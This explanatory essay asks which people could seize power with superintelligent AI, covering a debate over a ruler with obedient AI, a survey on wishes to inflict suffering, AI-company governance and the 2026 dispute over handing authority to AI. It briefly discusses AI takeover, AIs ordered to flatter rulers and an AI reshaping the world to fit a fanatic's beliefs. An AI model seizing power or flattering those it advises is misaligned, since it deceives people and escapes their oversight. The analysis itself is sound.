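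A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, no need for anyone's labour and a source of honest advice. He could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing himself, so even a little goodwill would be enough for him to do it, and Herd believes that most people have more goodwill than ill will towards others. Over decades or centuries, the ruler would also hear criticism and refine his values. For these reasons, Herd puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at only 1 to 10 per cent.

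He does not present this future as safe, and he would prefer to delay such AI. But he fears that giving it to many people would be worse, because they could use it to invent new weapons and even better AI, and the most vicious might strike first.

His opponent in a written debate, who uses the pseudonym cousin_it, thinks that people usually fare worse when their rulers are more powerful and less accountable. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrific to the Congolese, although his character was the same in both cases. Leopold exploited the Congolese for profit, which a ruler with superintelligent AI would not need to do. But cousin_it doubts that being unnecessary would protect people, since the early United States did not need Native Americans and still took their land. Even a ruler with good intentions might impose his religion or politics on everyone. He might also not want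 an honest adviser, because rulers have always liked yes-men and could order an AI to be one.

Herd partly concedes this last point. He expects a ruler to remember having told his AI to flatter him, and to see that as weakness. But he acknowledges that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that a ruler might demand flattery for this reason.

A commenter on Herd's essay objected that the rulers he excuses were willing to torture and rape whenever it brought them profit or pleasure. Someone who behaves well only because he has nothing to gain from cruelty is not a good person. Herd answered that he was discussing a world where the profit motive has disappeared. That addresses greed, but pleasure, pride and revenge would remain as motives for cruelty.

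The two men's historical evidence is hard to compare, because Herd can say of any cruel ruler that his power was not really secure. But China's famine counts against part of Herd's argument, because Peng Dehuai warned Mao before most of the deaths, and an honest adviser can help only a ruler who wants to listen.

Herd's argument is most convincing for egoists and careerists. They harm people to get money, labour or safety, and superintelligent AI could provide all three. A destructive ideologue harms people because his doctrine requires it, and wealth does not remove that reason. A leader with secure power loses as little by persecuting people as by being generous to them.

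### Would a fanatic reconsider?

Herd expects that most people who reflect long enough will want freedom and well-being for everyone. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives reasons to doubt that fanatics would, since they may want to be proved right more than they want the truth. For example, Yigal Amir assassinated Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently in part because he wanted predictions in the Torah to come true.

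The same essay describes a hypothetical leader of a theocratic state who gains control of superintelligent AI in 2040, after having thousands of people tortured and killed in the name of his faith. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. If it cared about his happiness, or about what he had valued all his life, it might spare him this and reshape the world to fit his beliefs instead.

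This is a thought experiment, and real zealots sometimes mellow when their surroundings change. But a ruler with absolute power could choose his surroundings, and he could make his present values permanent before he had time to reconsider them. Reflection is therefore least likely to moderate a fanatic who acts quickly.

The authors also tried to measure how many people would want to inflict extreme suffering if they could. They surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their criteria for inclusion. Their main measure counted people who gave all three of these answers:

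- If hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.
- The most evil people should feel unbearable pain "forever", rather than for minutes, years or not at all.
- At least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this.

In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent of respondents wanted to create hell, compared with 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Religion alone does not explain the pattern, since most people in both Britain and China are atheist or agnostic. The wish to create hell correlated modestly with sadism (0.25) and somewhat more strongly with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

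The survey is weak evidence of what anyone would do with real power. The questions were abstract, and agreeing with them had no consequences. Many people contradicted themselves from one question to the next, so the analysis required three consistent answers. Some may have clicked through quickly to earn their fee, and translation may have changed the meaning of the questions. The participants came from online panels that do not represent their countries. An average of about 180 people per country remained in the analysis, so chance could move each national figure by 5 or 6 percentage points. The survey recorded people's immediate answers, whereas Herd's claim is about what they would want after long reflection.

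Even if nine in ten of these respondents did not mean their answers or would change their minds, 1 to 2.5 per cent of people would remain. That is similar to the lower end of Herd's range for a horrible outcome, and it does not account for whether such people are more likely than others to seek power.

### The person who would actually seize power

Averages may be misleading because a usurper is not a random member of the public, as Davidson points out in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*.

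Davidson thinks a typical AI has better values than a typical person, because evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can monitor them closely. But an AI that seized power would probably have worse values than a typical AI, because its training would have failed in some important way. A person who seized power would also probably be worse than a typical person. People differ greatly in how moral they are, and Davidson thinks they are more prone than AI to sadism and revenge, so he tentatively concludes that a human takeover would be worse.

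He gives several reasons for doubt. Developers increasingly train AI on tasks that reward results rather than kindness, so future systems may be less decent than current ones. He agrees with Herd that a person who already rules the world has less reason to mistreat others. He also points out that whether people are willing to seize power depends more on their respect for law, cooperation and other people's freedom than on their ultimate goals. A usurper might therefore have ordinary goals but lack scruples about how to achieve them.

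The size of the selection effect matters a great deal. Suppose that 1 per cent of the people with an opportunity to seize power would do something horrific with it. They would make up 1 per cent of usurpers if they were no more likely than anyone else to take the opportunity, about 9 per cent if they were ten times as likely (0.10/1.09, close to the top of Herd's range), and about a third if they were 50 times as likely.

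## Who could seize power with AI, and what selection have they passed?

Only a few kinds of people are likely to get an opportunity to seize power with AI, and each kind has won a different competition to reach their position. Forethought expects that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try. Small groups could also have the opportunity if they stole a strong model, or if strong models became cheap.

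### Amodei's ranking

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has ranked the actors he fears most. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), puts them in this order:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already has an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies with competitive AI. AI tools need so few operators that a government could get round the safeguards that stop it turning its army and spies on its own citizens.
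3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centres. Their governments could confiscate the data centres and run models that they could not have built.
4. AI companies, which have the models, the expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users, but not the legitimacy or infrastructure of a state.

He judges them by their access to AI, the political power they start with and their history of repression. These criteria measure what an actor could do and has done, but give little information about how its leaders were selected. He also ranks institutions, although a person would have to give the orders. In China that person might be the party leader, a general or the head of a security agency.

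Amodei calls it "somewhat awkward" to discuss AI companies as the head of one. He also has a commercial interest in ranking them last and in limiting Chinese competition. According to Fortune (2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was more worried about companies in 2023, when he called control of AI by a few of them the "number two problem" after the existential risks. But Amodei has a good reason to put states first, since a company executive would have to acquire the army that a head of state already has.

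### Elected leaders

An American president can use an AI company's models without owning the company. The government can buy access, and it can also pressure the company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the federal government intervened twice within five weeks in mid-2026 to restrict or delay access to the most advanced models.

Presidents have won a party's nomination and then a national election. Voters can reject an extremist in either contest, but the penalty for extremism in congressional elections seems to have shrunk. Presidential candidates also do not need the long career that Gautam Mukunda's theory treats as a filter.

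Removing a US president early is very hard. The House has impeached presidents four times, but conviction requires two thirds of the Senate, which has never convicted one. Elections and the two-term limit are therefore the main protection, and they work only if the president respects them. The closest historical warning is Germany in 1933, where Hitler was legally appointed chancellor and escaped the limits on his office within two months.

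### Xi Jinping's long career

China's leader, Xi Jinping, is a good test of whether a long party career filters out ideologues, because few national leaders have been watched for so long by the people who chose them. He took his first county post in 1982 and became the party's general secretary in 2012. In between, he held posts in several cities and two provinces, and briefly ran Shanghai.

Even after all that scrutiny, outsiders knew little about what Xi would do. Many observers expected him to be a reformer like his father, whom Mao had purged and who later promoted economic reform. In January 2013 the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof predicted that Xi would revive economic reform, allow some political easing and release the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo. Instead Xi tightened the party's control over business, universities and the press. Liu died in custody in 2017, and in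 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the state presidency.

Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, argues in *On Xi Jinping* (2024) that Xi is a committed Marxist-nationalist who means what he says. He says Xi has moved politics towards Leninist party control, the economy towards the Marxist left and foreign policy towards the nationalist right. Rudd relies on a close reading of speeches and party documents, and some of his best evidence is that party doctrine changed before policy did. In 2017 the party redefined the main problem facing Chinese society, putting less emphasis on growth and more on unbalanced development. A few years later the government cracked down on technology companies and private tutoring.

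Others think Xi is pragmatic in his pursuit of power. In a 2009 cable later published by WikiLeaks, the American embassy in Beijing reported that someone who had known Xi when they were young thought ambition and self-protection drove him, not ideology. Some of Xi's later reversals fit that description. In December 2022, soon after street protests, his government dropped the strict Covid controls he had championed. Early in 2025 he met leading private entrepreneurs, including some whose companies had suffered in the crackdown, and encouraged them to invest.

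Much of Xi's record fits both readings. Humbling a billionaire can advance socialism and also weaken a possible rival. The readings lead to different predictions only when following the doctrine would reduce Xi's power. The Covid reversal is a poor test because Marxism does not require lockdowns. If Xi started a war over Taiwan that seemed likely to end his rule, that would be much stronger evidence for Rudd's reading.

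Neither reading settles how dangerous Xi would be with more power, because sincere Marxists are not necessarily destructive ideologues and pragmatists can do great harm. Since 2017 the Chinese government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, and the United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that this may amount to crimes against humanity. A government might do this to serve a doctrine or to secure its hold on a border region. The motive would matter more if AI made the ruler safe, because a ruler who represses people out of fear would then have no reason to continue, while one who does it for a doctrine still would.

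Xi also fits poorly with Mukunda's theory, which predicts that a filtered leader will govern much as his rivals would. Xi ended a system in which senior leaders shared power and stepped down on schedule. But the officials who promoted him may have wanted a strong leader after a corruption scandal shook the party in 2012. His father's rank may also have helped him through the filter. He reached the top even though he came last among the 151 alternate members of the Central Committee elected by the party congress in 1997.

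The Central Committee could in theory vote Xi out, but he chairs the commission that commands the army, has no obvious successor and has repeatedly purged senior officers. In October 2025 the party expelled nine of them, including He Weidong, one of the army's two most senior generals. The records of Stalin and Mao suggest that colleagues rarely act against a ruler who can carry out such purges.

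### China's shortage of chips

Xi's government can put heavy pressure on Chinese AI companies, but Amodei thinks China is several years behind the United States in mass-producing advanced chips. He expects the critical period for building very powerful AI to fall within those years, so he opposes selling chips to China.

The shortage is a bigger obstacle to dominating other countries than to controlling China. To dominate foreign rivals, a government needs better AI than they have, but to control its own citizens, it only needs better AI than those citizens have. Amodei similarly warns that several powers with equally good AI might each repress their own people indefinitely.

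### What investors select for

Founders of AI companies appoint themselves, and nobody vets their fitness to hold public power. Investors decide whether the company is likely to make money, engineers decide whether to work there, and customers decide whether to buy the product. These demanding tests probably eliminate some dogmatists who can't keep staff or admit that a product is failing. But customers choosing a chatbot have no reason to consider how its maker would use military power.

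Investors may even prefer eccentric founders. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $1 million investment in a company with a steady founder reliably returns $3 million. The same investment in a company with an eccentric founder has a 5 per cent chance of returning $200 million and otherwise loses everything, so it returns $10 million on average. A fund that backs 50 eccentric founders has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), which would more than cover the losses on the others. A country has only one head of government at a time, so it cannot spread its risk in this way.

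AI research offered far less money when the founders of some leading AI companies entered the field, so some of them probably had other motives, such as a belief that AI would transform the world and that they should influence how. Strong convictions do not make them fanatics, but some people who run AI companies may keep a belief even when acting on it costs them money.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

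On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI's business. The nonprofit's board had six members, including Altman, and the four who decided to remove him had the legal power to do so.

The board's decision to fire Altman lasted four days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman. Many employees were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman came back, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

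The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI. The firm attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) reported. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

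These events show that a board can have the legal power to remove a chief executive but be unable to make the removal last. They don't show whether Altman should have gone. Selectorate theory explains the outcome fairly well, because Altman needed the support of employees and investors, and most of them expected to do better if he stayed. The board resembled the Soviet committee that voted against Khrushchev in 1957, whose decision more powerful people refused to accept.

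OpenAI's employees could overrule the board because the company could not function without them. AI is weakening this leverage. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). If AI takes over most research as well, a board might be able to replace a popular chief executive without losing the company. But a chief executive who controls the AI systems might be able to ignore both the board and the staff.

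### Boards and votes in 2026

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) guarantees this control as long as the Foundation keeps a special class of shares. The Foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds.

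This check is strong on paper, but mostly the same people sit on both boards. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not also directors of the company. One is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the directors at the time of the reorganisation as largely deferring to Altman. Under OpenAI's safety framework, Altman or someone designated in his place makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee steps in.

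Anthropic divides power differently. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, says the company's seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters. If a majority of them cannot agree, that share follows the votes of the public shareholders, who otherwise cannot affect the outcome. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

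If the trustees decide by majority, three people could choose enough directors to replace Amodei. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Vacancies can also weaken the trust. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026, before the company sold shares to the public. That left the trust's directors with three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

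Both companies still give outsiders more formal power over the chief executive than Meta does. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of Meta's votes, so its other shareholders cannot remove him.

Amodei himself doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is enough for AI companies. He suggests the companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware and not to let one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Such promises would make misconduct easier to recognise, but somebody would still have to enforce them.

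### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of these companies argued in public about whether people should stay in charge. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view compare it with self-driving cars, arguing that once the machine is clearly safer, insisting on a human driver leads to more deaths.

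Mills cited a February interview in which Amodei said that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the belief that people will give up control "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles". He added that not everyone who expects this thinks it is good.

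Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he argued neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug, and said he had mixed views on the second. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for praising human control while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

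Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", and Altman had used almost the same words that month about gradually handing society over to AI. At the end of November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman went further and proposed that AI companies agree to limit how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each step, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

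"Human control" of AI can mean very different things, including a dictator commanding an obedient AI army. Amodei's demand that AI answer to "legitimate democratic processes" excludes that case, and so does Altman's call at the United Nations for international oversight.

These statements are weak evidence of what the speakers would do with great power. Each speaker runs or represents a company that needs customers, staff and the goodwill of governments, so even someone who planned to seize power later would promise to keep people in charge.

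### Officers and security chiefs

Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that, with too few "fingers on the button", one person or a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. This danger applies to generals and intelligence chiefs, though he does not rank them separately.

Military officers get access to advanced AI through their governments. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For now, superiors and suppliers may notice if an officer misuses these systems. An officer who commanded large numbers of autonomous weapons would have a much better opportunity to seize power.

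Generals have usually spent at least 25 years in uniform, and at each promotion their superiors could have ended their careers. This is stricter vetting than presidents or founders face, but its effect on ideologues depends on what the superiors want. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for example, exist to protect the revolution as well as the country, so zeal may help an officer's career there.

Elsewhere, soldiers who seize power usually seem to be careerists, judging by Thorsen's obituaries and the University of Copenhagen's research on officers. That slightly reduces the risk of a destructive ideologue taking power, but not the risk of a coup.

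Heads of state can dismiss military officers far more easily than anyone can dismiss a head of state. President Trump removed General Charles Q. Brown, the highest-ranking American officer, in February 2025 without giving a reason. This power protects civilian rule, but it also lets a leader who is planning a coup replace independent officers with obedient ones.

### Fanatical regimes, thieves and small groups

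The regimes that come closest to open fanaticism today have little advanced AI. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that fanatical ideologies control only a small fraction of the world economy, and Amodei writes that North Korea has no significant AI industry.

Their doctrines are partly responsible for this. Building advanced AI takes money, scarce chips from foreign suppliers and many skilled people. Fanatical governments tend to impoverish their countries, provoke sanctions and drive out or exclude talent. The Taliban, for example, have banned women from universities in Afghanistan. This is a kind of filter, but it acts on countries rather than on the people competing to lead them.

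Poverty does not reliably keep destructive ideologues from controlling advanced technology. Poor countries can catch up if a weapon matters enough to them. China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, soon after the Great Leap Forward famine, and North Korea tested one in 2006. Fanatics can also take over a country that is already advanced. The Nazis gained control of Germany's existing scientific and industrial strength in 1933.

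Theft could give a fanatical regime a strong model without the cost of training one. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal them. Even a poor country can have excellent hackers. The FBI, for example, blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a single exchange in February 2025.

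Someone who stole a powerful AI model would still need hardware to run it. Amodei expects the computers used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies of it. A group with a thousandth of that computing power could therefore run only thousands. The stolen model would also fall behind as its developer produced better ones, unless the thief could improve it. This is why *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* recommends controlling computing hardware as well as improving security.

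Cheaper models would let more groups obtain powerful AI without stealing it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Epoch AI researchers and colleagues, estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, training that costs $1 billion today would cost about $16 million in four years, even if chips did not improve. Developers also release some strong models for anyone to download. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the industry as divided over whether it is safer to spread powerful AI or contain it. Spreading it makes a monopoly less likely, but it also gives fanatical groups better tools.

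Those tools would probably be more useful for destruction than for taking power. A group trying to seize a country needs an advantage over a government that may have better AI, but it may need only enough knowledge to make a weapon to cause a disaster. Amodei treats small groups mainly as a risk for such disasters and expects larger, established actors to be the main threat in a struggle for power.

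The closest precedent is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with thousands of followers that believed the world was about to end. It recruited trained scientists and planned to overthrow the government. In 1993 it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo, but used a harmless strain. In 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The police then arrested its leaders. Aum had not won any contest for public power, and its technical incompetence protected Japan more than political selection did. Good AI advice could help a similar group avoid such technical mistakes.

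### The candidates compared

Amodei's order mostly follows access to AI and existing power. Ranking the same candidates by how they were selected would move the companies up the list of concerns, because investors do not vet founders for public power, and would move most professional officers down. It would not clearly move China down, because its leaders' long careers have tested their loyalty to the party and the man at the top is very hard to remove.

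| Who | Access to advanced AI in late 2026 | Contest they won | Who can remove them | Closest historical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's leader | Strong domestic companies, but years behind in making advanced chips | About 30 years of promotion inside one party | In theory the Central Committee | Mao's party, and the purges that protected Stalin |
| American president | Government contracts, and influence over the leading companies | A primary and a national election | Voters, or Congress with two thirds of the Senate | Studies of extremist candidates, and Germany in 1933 |
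| Heads of AI companies | The most direct access, including to unreleased models | Competition for investors, staff and customers | Boards on paper, but staff and investors may overrule them | Altman's return in 2023, and Mukunda's unfiltered leaders |
| Military and security chiefs | Through government contracts | Decades of promotion by superiors | The head of state | Military coups, usually by careerists |
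| Small groups | Public models, or stolen ones with little hardware | None for public power | Police, armies or rival groups | Aum Shinrikyo |
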